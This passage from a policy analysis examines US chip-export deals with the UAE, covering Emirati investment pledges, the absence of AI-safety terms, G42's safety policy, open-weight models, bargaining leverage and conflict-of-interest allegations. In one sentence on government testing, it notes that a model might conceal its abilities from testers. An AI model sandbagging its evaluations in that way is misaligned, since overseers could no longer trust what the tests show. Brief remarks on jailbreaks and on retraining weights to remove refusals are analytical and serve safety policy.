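Several Emirati investments could count towards the promise. MGX has stakes in Aligned and Stargate. Mubadala's investment arm jointly led a $1.375 billion funding round for Crusoe, an American data-centre developer. Core42 runs computing clusters in four American states, including a new one in Buffalo, New York. Core42 was already using a cluster in California before the framework, so some of this capacity is older than the promise.

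The wording allows all of these, but they add different amounts of computing power. Core42's new cluster adds capacity. The purchase of Aligned gave existing data centres new owners, and will add capacity only if they expand faster than the previous owners would have.

For now the UAE has little to match on the new campus, where the first 200 megawatts are not yet in service. Those 200 megawatts cost about $6 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt that Reuters reported for Stargate UAE, or $9 billion at Peng Xiao's estimate of $45 billion per gigawatt, which includes energy infrastructure. If Washington measured the promise in money and counted company takeovers, MGX could cover that amount by paying 15 to 23 percent of the price of Aligned. MGX's actual share is not public.

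Just Security noted that the Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE on its investment pledges before approving chips for G42, but the department has never said which investments satisfied it. The omission will matter more if the Abu Dhabi project reaches its planned 5 gigawatts, because at the same prices the UAE would have to support $150 billion to $225 billion of American data centres.

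## Do the deals require anything on AI safety?

No published part of the deals requires anyone to test an AI model, hold back a dangerous one or report an accident involving one. The closest thing to a safety term is in the contract between Microsoft and G42, which covers "responsible AI", but the companies have not released the wording. G42 has its own safety policy, and Emirati developers test the models they publish. This work appears to be voluntary, and no published term would make G42 lose its chips if the work stopped.

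### A secure data centre with an unsafe model

Suppose G42 runs a data hall of GB300 chips in Abu Dhabi exactly as the US government wants. Every chip is at its recorded location, vetted staff control physical access, and no customer has Chinese owners. An Emirati developer passes all the checks, rents the hall and trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The developer never tests for this ability and publishes the model's weights.

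Nobody in this case has broken a security commitment, because the chips stayed where they were, no thief gained access, and the customer was authorised. An AI safety obligation would have applied to the model itself. It would have required the developers to check for the dangerous ability before release and, if they found it, to add safeguards or keep the weights private.

Security measures that prevent the theft of a dangerous model's weights also serve safety, because they protect the public as well as the owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts such "containment measures" among the ways to manage catastrophic risk. But they only help if the developer wants to keep the model private, and they don't stop a paying customer from misusing the model or the model from causing harm while acting on its own.

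### What the four texts contain

| Text | Test models | Limit dangerous capabilities | Report AI incidents | Restrict uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGAA, April 2024 | Unknown; covers "responsible AI" | Unknown | Unknown | Chinese firms may not train models |
| May 2025 framework | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published on the purpose of a model |
| November 2025 authorisations | Nothing published | Nothing published | "Reporting requirements", content unknown | Unknown |
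| July 2026 rule | No | No | No | General export rules on weapons and military intelligence still apply |

According to Microsoft, the IGAA's promise to match American standards extends to responsible AI, and the UAE Embassy calls the standards binding. What the promise requires depends on what the American standards require. When Microsoft and G42 signed the agreement, President Biden's executive order required developers to give the government safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The best-known federal guidance that remains, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary. The IGAA may require G42 to test its models, or it may only hold G42 to guidance that is voluntary for American companies.

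One phrase in the joint statement of May 2025 comes close to a safety requirement. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the campus would meet security standards and "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure", but the phrase is about infrastructure and doesn't specify what anyone must do. In November 2025 the department attached "security and reporting requirements" to the chips for G42 and Humain. Reports to BIS could in principle cover accidents with AI models, but the department's emphasis on security suggests that they cover chips and customers.

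Only the July 2026 rule is public in full. Its closest equivalent to a limit on dangerous AI is the general rules on prohibited uses, which the Federal Register notice leaves in force. Those rules depend on what the supplier knows about the buyer's purpose, so a company that trains a general-purpose model with no interest in weapons would not normally trigger them, even if the model could later help someone else build a weapon. The July 2026 rule also lifted some of the prohibited-use limits on supplying missile projects in the UAE.

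The operative terms of the other three arrangements are private and could include AI safety requirements. But both governments and G42 have been keen to publicise safeguards, so they would probably have announced a duty to test models. G42 attributes its policy on advanced models to a voluntary pledge at an international summit, not to any agreement with Washington.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American chip policy to imposing a safety duty, but it only required trusted companies to give notice of training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

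### G42's own safety policy

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. Twenty companies eventually signed. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. G42 published its own in February 2025, after working on it with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

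Under the policy, G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their lives for the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model crosses the policy's threshold for biological weapons if, for example, it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop one. When a model crosses a threshold, G42 has to apply stronger safeguards, which it ranks on two four-level scales. One scale covers deployment, from basic protections up through real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and phased release. The other covers the security of model weights, from weights safe enough to publish openly to weights that need encryption and several people's consent to access. METR lists G42 among the companies that set conditions for halting the development or release of a model.

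G42 has described the policy as broader than it is. In its launch announcement, G42 claimed the policy had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", which come from models that act without supervision. But G42's own summary of the policy lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition, and METR found thresholds just for biological and cyber risks.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, G42 came third with 24 percent, and Microsoft scored 18 percent. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its policy, so the ranking is not fully independent. They scored written commitments and did not check whether companies kept them.

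The best evidence on practice is G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025). By then G42 had set up review committees, required both automated and manual red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and given 92 percent of its full-time staff basic training in responsible AI. Its review committee can halt a project that poses an unacceptable risk. But G42 was still putting its procedures for reporting AI incidents in place, and it described annual external audits as a future step. It published no results from tests for biological or cyber capabilities.

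Senior G42 executives lead the board that oversees the company's AI safety policy, according to Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework*. If they weakened the policy, the July 2026 rule would give BIS no specific ground to object.

### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

G42, Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi also set up a foundation in February 2025. It was to employ 15 research professors from MBZUAI and write guidance on responsible AI for energy, finance and health (Rose 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation*). G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders.

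The foundation focuses mainly on helping countries use AI. In *Advancing Sovereign AI Across the Global South*, Shields, speaking for the foundation, complained that too few governments had working systems in health care or education and offered them a "repeatable playbook". The playbook includes safety guardrails, data pipelines and delivery partners. It may well improve how governments use AI, but the foundation's published aims do not include inspecting G42 or stopping the release of a model.

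### Open models from Abu Dhabi

Emirati developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run them without G42's chips or permission. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (MBZUAI 2025). Its developers tested it on 100 cases from each of several safety benchmarks. The model refused harmful requests almost perfectly throughout long conversations, but did much worse at recognising cyber and physical dangers. *K2-Think* (2025) acknowledges "significant room for improvement" in refusing to help with cyberattacks, one of the two dangers in G42's own policy.

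Other Emirati tests have a similar design. *K2-V2* (2025), on a later MBZUAI model, lists the benchmarks on which the model scored below 0.8. More than half involved jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute tested a small reasoning model on 81,970 prompts, and *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports a safety score of about 98 percent for the model's answers.

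These tests mostly measure whether a model refuses. That matters for a model behind a company's website, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. For an open model, it matters more how much the model could help an attacker after such retraining. Refusal rates don't measure this, because a model that refuses 98 percent of the time may still be capable of serious harm, and some models may be too weak to be dangerous even if they fail to refuse.

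In November 2026 MBZUAI released six more models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes evaluations of the models' safety in conversation and as agents. MBZUAI published the weights, the pre-training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions, mostly under a licence that lets anyone use them. Outside researchers can therefore look for problems, and a Chinese company barred from renting G42's chips in quantity can download the finished models for free.

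### A month of training in Abu Dhabi

The chips that Commerce authorised for G42 in November 2025 are enough to train a much larger model. California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a GB300 can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, the time needed is:

- 35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
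- 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

Microsoft counts its GB300s in A100 equivalents, so its figures cannot be used to confirm the chip's speed. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate UAE is a better check. Combined with the reported 100,000 chips, it implies that a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, which gives the same 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the GB300. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the run would take about 17 days. With 16-bit numbers at 30 percent utilisation, it would take about 44 days.

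The calculation assumes that G42 has received all 35,000 chips, connected them in one cluster and is using them for nothing else. G42 has not confirmed any of this. But it has been able to buy more chips since July, and 100,000 would do the same work in 12 days.

MBZUAI has so far trained on a much smaller scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. That puts the most demanding pre-training run described in *K2-Horizon*, for a 32-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4 percent of California's threshold. The largest model in the family needed even less, because it uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Yet that model outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of how well AI agents use software tools, so a threshold based on training compute alone can miss capable models.

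### Which law would apply?

Which safety rules apply depends more on who trains the model and where they sell it than on where the chips are. If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, California's SB 53 should still apply, because it regulates developers and OpenAI is a Californian company. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

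California would have much more trouble enforcing the law against G42. It might have a claim if G42 offered the model to Californians, and G42's subsidiary Core42 has used a computing cluster in the state. The claim would be doubtful at best if G42 trained the model in Abu Dhabi and sold it only in the Gulf.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained them, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. G42 already teaches its staff about the Act and classifies its AI systems in a similar way to the Act. The EU has achieved this through access to its market, without supplying any chips.

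G42's transparency report cites the UAE's AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines, which are guidance, and oversight by the AI ministry, but no statute that requires tests of advanced models. American export law would still govern who received the chips and, above the November 2026 threshold, whether Chinese customers could use them. If G42 trained a model for Gulf customers only, using 10²⁶ operations, none of these rules would clearly require it to test the model or tell anyone about it.

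### Why the deals leave safety out

The governments have not explained the omission, so the reasons can only be inferred. One possible reason is that the United States had few AI safety rules of its own to ask partners to adopt. In May 2025 no federal statute required OpenAI or Microsoft to test models for dangerous capabilities, and California had not yet passed SB 53. Emirati negotiators could fairly have objected to G42 taking on duties that its American competitors did not have.

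BIS originally justified the chip controls on the grounds that AI models could help to design weapons of mass destruction. That reason could have supported safety conditions for every buyer, but BIS used it to decide which countries and companies could have the chips. BIS officials know how to check goods and customers, but judging a model takes different skills. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also in the Commerce Department, has those skills, but none of the public texts gives it a role.

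The Trump administration also wanted to sell chips, and new duties on models would have invited the same complaints it had made about the AI Diffusion Rule. This is probably a weaker explanation than the other two, since the administration accepted some delay to sales for security reasons.

### "Chips for Peace"

The best-known proposal for using chips to secure safety rules is older than most of the deals. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies make three commitments and open them to most other states:

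- **Safety regulation.** Each member requires developers of the most advanced models to meet common standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Developers test for specific dangerous capabilities before release. If a model has none, the scheme leaves it alone.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI help the others, for example with subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
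- **Non-proliferation.** Members keep dangerous models away from non-members through cybersecurity, export controls and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

O'Keefe's commitments depend on one another. Shared benefits compensate a state for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting the members that regulate. A state that breaks the rules risks being expelled and losing access to chips.

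The Gulf deals include much of O'Keefe's third commitment, nonproliferation, and a commercial version of the second, benefit-sharing, in which the partner pays full price. They omit the first, domestic safety regulation. They also place most duties on the partner, whereas O'Keefe would have the United States regulate its own developers too.

The case for adding safety terms is that Washington already has the means to enforce them. A state that will open its data centres to auditors to get chips might also agree to have its most powerful models tested. Terms are also much easier to agree on before the chips arrive. O'Keefe warned that a recipient could take shared computing power or model weights and then leave the agreement. G42 would keep its chips even if its approval lapsed.

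O'Keefe acknowledged the weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so strict controls are harder to justify. Nobody knew whether inspectors could verify how chips had been used at a cost that states would accept. Governments might also be lenient with their national champions. That risk is especially high in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser chairs the company that a regulator would have to oversee, so an outside body would need to take part in the testing.

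### Do American operators already provide the safeguards?

For some American models served from the Gulf, a safety clause in a chip deal would add little to what the developers have already promised. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published safety frameworks. Microsoft's own framework covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, as well as highly autonomous models, a wider range than G42's.

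The argument fails when someone else develops the model. An operator that rents out chips can check who its customer is without testing what the customer builds, and G42 can now buy chips and run them itself. METR's list of companies with safety policies also includes only six of the eight American companies that BIS approved in July. Apple and Oracle were not on it in December 2025, although Oracle is due to help run Stargate UAE.

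The existing policies are also loose. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise only to "consider" important steps such as pausing development, and that some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that "important challenges remain" in governing AI. A company can revise a voluntary policy on its own, but it would need BIS's consent to change a condition of its chip approval.

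### Would safety terms send buyers to China?

The danger is real because a buyer who chose Huawei would avoid both the safety and the security terms that the United States sets. A G42 executive has complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less demanding competitors.

G42 scrapped its Chinese hardware to meet a condition far more expensive than a model test. It has also publicly promised to evaluate its models and allow annual external reviews. If BIS made those promises binding, the main change for G42 would be that it could no longer drop them.

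Buyers' reactions would depend on the details. Few customers will ever rent tens of thousands of chips for a month, so a duty that began at 10²⁶ operations would affect almost none of them. But an American veto over every Emirati model would give Washington power over a project that the UAE regards as a mark of national independence, and the UAE might well buy slower Chinese chips to avoid it. Emirati officials would also have reason to fear that American testers could pass commercial secrets to G42's competitors.

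### A minimal safety clause

A clause that avoided these problems could be short. For the companies on the approved list, it might require four things:

1. The operator notifies both governments before anyone uses its American chips to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Before the developer sells the model or publishes its weights, an agreed outside body tests how far it could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.
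3. If the model crosses an agreed threshold, the developer keeps the weights private and delays the release until its safeguards pass a second test.
4. The operator and the developer report serious incidents to both governments within 15 days, as in California.

The duty to give notice would be the easiest to check. A training run of this size occupies 35,000 GB300s for about a month, or 5,000 for almost eight months, and leaves traces in bills and electricity use. G42's planned monitoring system could also detect such a run if it works as described. A developer might split the run among several accounts or sites, so the operator would have to add up the computing use of customers under common ownership.

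Governments have some experience with these tests. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as released on 16 July and due to be published openly by 27 July, so a first assessment can apparently take less than two weeks. But a model might conceal its abilities from its testers, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and a quick assessment could also miss what an expert would find with more time.

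Outsiders would notice if a developer published weights in breach of the clause, though by then nobody could recall the copies. Incidents would be the hardest part to verify, because companies would be reporting their own accidents. G42's employees and partners can raise concerns about AI through an anonymous hotline run by another firm. The clause could require the hotline's operator to pass serious reports to both governments.

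The 10²⁶ threshold would exempt models like K2-Horizon. The governments could add a second trigger for any open model that did well on an agreed set of dangerous tasks, but more developers' models would then need testing. G42 could pass the duties on through its contracts, since it has already drawn up terms that bind the companies using its models. BIS would have to impose the same clause on the American operators in the UAE, or a developer could avoid the tests by renting from Oracle.

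G42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, which gives the bureau a convenient time to start. The Emirati armed forces, whose approval has no expiry date, would be harder to include. O'Keefe expected states to resist safety rules most strongly when the government itself was the developer.

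## How long does American bargaining power last?

The United States has the most leverage over a chip buyer before the chips arrive, and it keeps some for as long as the buyer wants newer ones. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and in late 2026 no Chinese supplier appeared able to replace Nvidia at the scale the Gulf planned. But the UAE won its best terms in July 2026, when G42 had received few chips. So far, war and American politics have changed the bargain more than chip deliveries have.

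### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about American companies abroad, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how a company loses bargaining power after it invests, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a mining company invests, it can demand low taxes and a long concession, because the host government needs its money and expertise and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine and built the railway, it can't move them. The government can then raise taxes, insist on a share of the business or take it over.

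Aramco, which produced Saudi Arabia's oil, is a famous example from the Gulf. American oil companies owned it until 1973, when the Saudi government took a quarter of the company. The government raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980.

A data centre in Abu Dhabi is very hard to move once it is built. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 announcements, lists what a dissatisfied Gulf government could do: freeze its payments, go back to Chinese companies, or even try to seize the chips. It would also have milder options. For example, if G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE and rents them to OpenAI, as Epoch AI thinks likely, G42 could ask for a higher rent when the contract is up for renewal. OpenAI would have trouble finding a gigawatt of capacity elsewhere at short notice.

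The comparison is imperfect because the US government is not an investor in these projects. If the bargain failed, Washington would lose influence over how G42 used the chips, and American companies would lose money. The UAE also has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, and the US government could freeze those assets in a serious dispute. Few of the governments Vernon studied had so much to lose in the investor's home country.

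### Why newer chips renew the bargain

Vernon's argument works best for mines and oil fields. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, tested it in 1987 on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in 49 developing countries and found no general shift of power to the host country. Where technology kept changing, the host still needed the parent company, and the company's bargaining position could even improve.

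AI chips improve quickly. By the performance measure in US export rules, a GB300 from 2025 has about twelve times the performance of an A100 from 2020, an average improvement of about 64 percent a year. At that rate, a three-year-old chip has less than a quarter of a new one's performance. This measure overstates the improvement in newer chips, but the gap is large on any measure. An old chip also does less work for the same electricity, so the owner of a site with a fixed power supply has a strong reason to replace it.

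Chips also break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about half to faulty processors or their memory. To keep such a cluster running, an operator needs spare parts and software updates, which come mainly from American companies.

These needs give Washington less power over a buyer that doesn't want to train the most advanced models. An ageing chip can run an existing model for years. In July 2026, Just Security reported signs that Gulf demand for the best chips was weakening. Most new deals, such as Aramco's with IBM on industrial AI and G42's with the Spanish bank Santander, were about applying existing technology.

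Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers can get more out of the same hardware with better algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals despite the export controls. This is a good example, but better algorithms also help the owners of new chips, so a country with old ones would still fall behind. That might not matter to a country that only wanted a good chatbot for its ministries. American leverage therefore depends partly on Gulf leaders continuing to want an AI industry that can compete with America's.

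### What Washington could still do after delivery

| Step | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further exports, for example by letting G42's approval lapse in April 2027 | Prevents expansion and replacement | Installed chips keep running |
| Put a company on the Entity List | Can also cut off parts, software and other American goods | Would hurt the company's American partners and damage relations with the host |
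| Restrict the use of installed chips | Can make it illegal to serve certain customers | BIS must find out who the customers are |
| Restrict repairs and spare parts | The cluster shrinks as chips fail | Works slowly, and the owner can stockpile parts |
| Order American operators to withdraw | Removes staff, models and software quickly | Does little at sites that G42 runs itself |

BIS has already shown that it will regulate chips after delivery. Its November 2026 rule on remote access can apply to installed chips even if the current holder took no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. BIS is using access to future chips to control the use of existing ones, since operators that miss the February 2027 deadline to get a licence for their large Chinese customers "face future export restrictions".

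BIS may be able to restrict repairs as well. In May 2026 it told legitimate data-centre operators that its guidance on Chinese-owned companies did not require them to stop using or servicing chips "until further notice", according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. The statement did not concern the Gulf deals, but its wording suggests BIS believes it could order operators to stop.

None of these steps would bring the chips back, and American officials have no known way to switch them off remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch".

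### How the Iran war changed the bargain

Before the war, some observers thought the Gulf states were buying American AI partly for protection. If American companies had billions of dollars at stake in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, Washington would have a reason to defend the region even when it no longer needed the oil. But the data centres did not deter Iran, which attacked Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. The servers were still offline in July, according to Just Security. That month, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

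The fighting also raised costs at sites that Iran did not hit, by disrupting ports, delaying shipments and making materials more expensive. Skilled workers may be harder to keep, especially in the UAE, which relies on foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States.

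Just Security estimates that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and yearly war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Connecting a 100-megawatt data centre takes about two years in the United States, two months longer than it took in the UAE before the war, so the delay would put the UAE four months behind. Insuring Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, at the $30 billion price Reuters reported, would cost about $150 million a year.

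These assumptions leave out the cost of a direct hit. A lower return than in the United States can still be a profit, and G42 may accept it because the Emirati government wants an AI industry at home. Amazon or Microsoft, however, can build elsewhere. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reports that Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October 2026 that the company's plans for the region "have not changed". That is weak evidence about the risk, because Nvidia mainly sells the chips, and the data centres' owners and operators bear most of the danger after the sale.

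The Iran war made the UAE a worse place to build data centres but a more valuable ally. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that Emirati officials cited India's example when they approached the White House. They wanted the kind of better trade treatment that India had gained after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that helping against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

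Vernon's theory explains little of this. G42 had received only a first batch of chips when BIS eased the controls in July, so hardware already in the UAE can't have added much bargaining power. American companies' plans may have helped, since the new rule also freed Microsoft and OpenAI from licensing requirements for their sites in the UAE. But BIS gave mostly military reasons, and the UAE's military value may decline after the war.

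### Could the Gulf buy from China instead?

In 2025 the UAE could not have bought Chinese chips instead on anything like the planned scale. Just Security reported estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips that year. Even if the UAE had bought them all, it would have had fewer chips than the 500,000 a year in the unpublished American draft, and each would have been less powerful than Nvidia's best. Chinese customers already wanted more than SMIC could make. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

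Huawei's output has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies still rent American chips, which suggests that Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home. A Gulf government that broke with Washington would have to compete with those companies for Huawei's chips.

Even so, the possibility of Chinese competition has helped the Gulf states. The Trump administration justified the 2025 deals partly by arguing that if the United States didn't sell chips to the Middle East, China would. American officials who believed this had a reason to ask for less in return, whether or not Huawei could have supplied the chips.

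Gulf investors are also investing outside both countries. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Chatham House thinks unpredictable American policy gives partners good reason to spread their dependence. But Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, so MGX has diversified its models and locations more than its chips.

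### The trouble at Nvidia

The Gulf's dependence on one supplier became more obvious when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day after President Trump publicly called for his return. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but wanted Nvidia to continue an internal investigation of its compliance with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

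Huang's return removes one worry for Gulf leaders, who had personal relationships with him, but Nvidia still faces scrutiny. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) quotes Republican Senator Pete Ricketts as saying that the company still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips".

Three days after Huang's return, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. BIS had just begun to require licences for all four countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters report, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary and does not mention any halt in shipments to the Gulf.

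The halt supports the argument that new chips renew the bargain. Malaysia and Singapore already had large data-centre industries, but Washington still imposed a licence requirement and Nvidia cut off deliveries within days. TradeArabia's *Nvidia rules out Jensen Huang comeback as quarterly revenue more than doubles* (2026) reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled, so the company also had plenty of other customers and room to be cautious.

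### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's company

Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million. They would pay half up front, including $187 million to Trump family entities, according to a news account quoted in *Senate Democrats Demand Hearing on Trump's UAE Crypto Deal* (2026). In May 2025, the same month as the US–UAE framework, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

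Democrats in Congress say these payments bought influence. In June 2026 a group of senators alleged that the UAE received a series of favourable decisions after investing in the company, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said of the July easing that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. When Trump was asked on television in November whether foreign investors were buying influence through World Liberty, he said he did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026).

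No public document shows that anyone traded chips for the stake, and some evidence suggests otherwise. G42 waited ten months after the agreement for its first authorisation under Trump. Humain received the same limit on the same day, although the Saudis had not bought the stake. The Biden administration had helped broker Microsoft's investment in G42, so American support for the partnership began well before the purchase.

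The July 2026 rule is harder to explain this way, because Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. The UAE's help in the war, the stake, or both could plausibly explain the difference. Internal records from Commerce and the White House might settle the question.

President Trump had a conflict of interest even if no one made a corrupt bargain. He had to decide how hard to press a government whose national security adviser had put $500 million into the Trump family's business. Trump also owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia shares, according to a Reuters review of his disclosures cited by China Money Network. A White House spokesperson said that outside institutions manage the investments and that neither Trump nor his family can direct them. But the value of the shares still depends partly on how many chips Nvidia is allowed to sell. Partner governments may reasonably wonder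 whether an American threat to cut off chips is serious when the president would lose money by carrying it out.

### What could a new Congress do?

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to *State of WLFI* in WLFireside (2026), a newsletter critical of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Until the new Congress meets in January 2027, they can ask Commerce for its agreements with the UAE but can't compel an answer. After that, they will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. In the January staff report *Professionalized Corruption*, House Oversight Democrats (2026) had already committed to investigating how Trump's business interests affect official decisions.

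The investigations would begin about three months before G42's approval expires. BIS could still extend the approval, but officials would probably have to defend the decision at a hearing where the documents were available. That prospect may already have influenced BIS. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency issued the November rule amid predictions of "intense congressional oversight".

Congress has less power to change the policy itself. One of Hancock's interviewees pointed out that the executive branch controls export licences. Congress could pass a law to restore the licence requirement for the UAE, but Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. Lawmakers would have a better chance of adding conditions to a bill the president wants to sign, as they are trying to do with chip security in the annual defence bill.

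### How easily could a later president reverse the deals?

A new president will take office in January 2029 and could reverse the July 2026 rule without consulting Congress or the public. Export controls can change quickly, as another rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted organisations. Six weeks later it suspended that change for a year, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension by two months, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Exporters have had to plan for a rule that could return at short notice.

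This flexibility makes American threats more believable but American promises less so. A Gulf government that knows Washington can withdraw its favours quickly has a reason to behave well, but also a reason to offer little in return for access that may not outlast the president. Just Security warned in 2025 that deals made so quickly might not survive a change of party in Washington, and in 2026 it judged the UAE's new status vulnerable for the same reason.

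A Democratic president would not necessarily cut off the UAE's access to American chips. Biden's officials wanted G42 aligned with the United States and licensed chips for Microsoft's sites in the UAE, though they moved slowly and attached conditions. A return to individual licences seems more likely than a ban.

By then the country could have many more chips. If G42 finishes Stargate UAE's first gigawatt in 2028 and fills it, the site will hold roughly 500,000. The new administration could set conditions on replacement chips, but it would have to accept the ones already installed, and OpenAI and its customers might depend on them by then.

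## Why bargain with one state at a time instead of writing common rules?

A powerful state can often get more from its partners by bargaining with each of them separately, because they can't refuse together. It can also move quickly, keep the terms private and ask each partner for something different. The drawbacks tend to come later. Rules differ from country to country, business moves to the partner with the loosest ones, and each new partner starts by demanding the favours that earlier partners received.

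The UAE made a similar bargain in 2009, when it gave up uranium enrichment as part of a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. American officials hoped that its neighbours would accept the same terms. None did, and in July 2026 the United States signed a looser agreement with Saudi Arabia.

### The hub and its spokes

The chip deals follow a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which one central state makes separate deals with many others that have no obligations to one another. The name comes from America's alliances in East Asia. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the allies there "spokes on a wheel", according to the political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa. The United States signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which did not promise to defend one another the way NATO members do.

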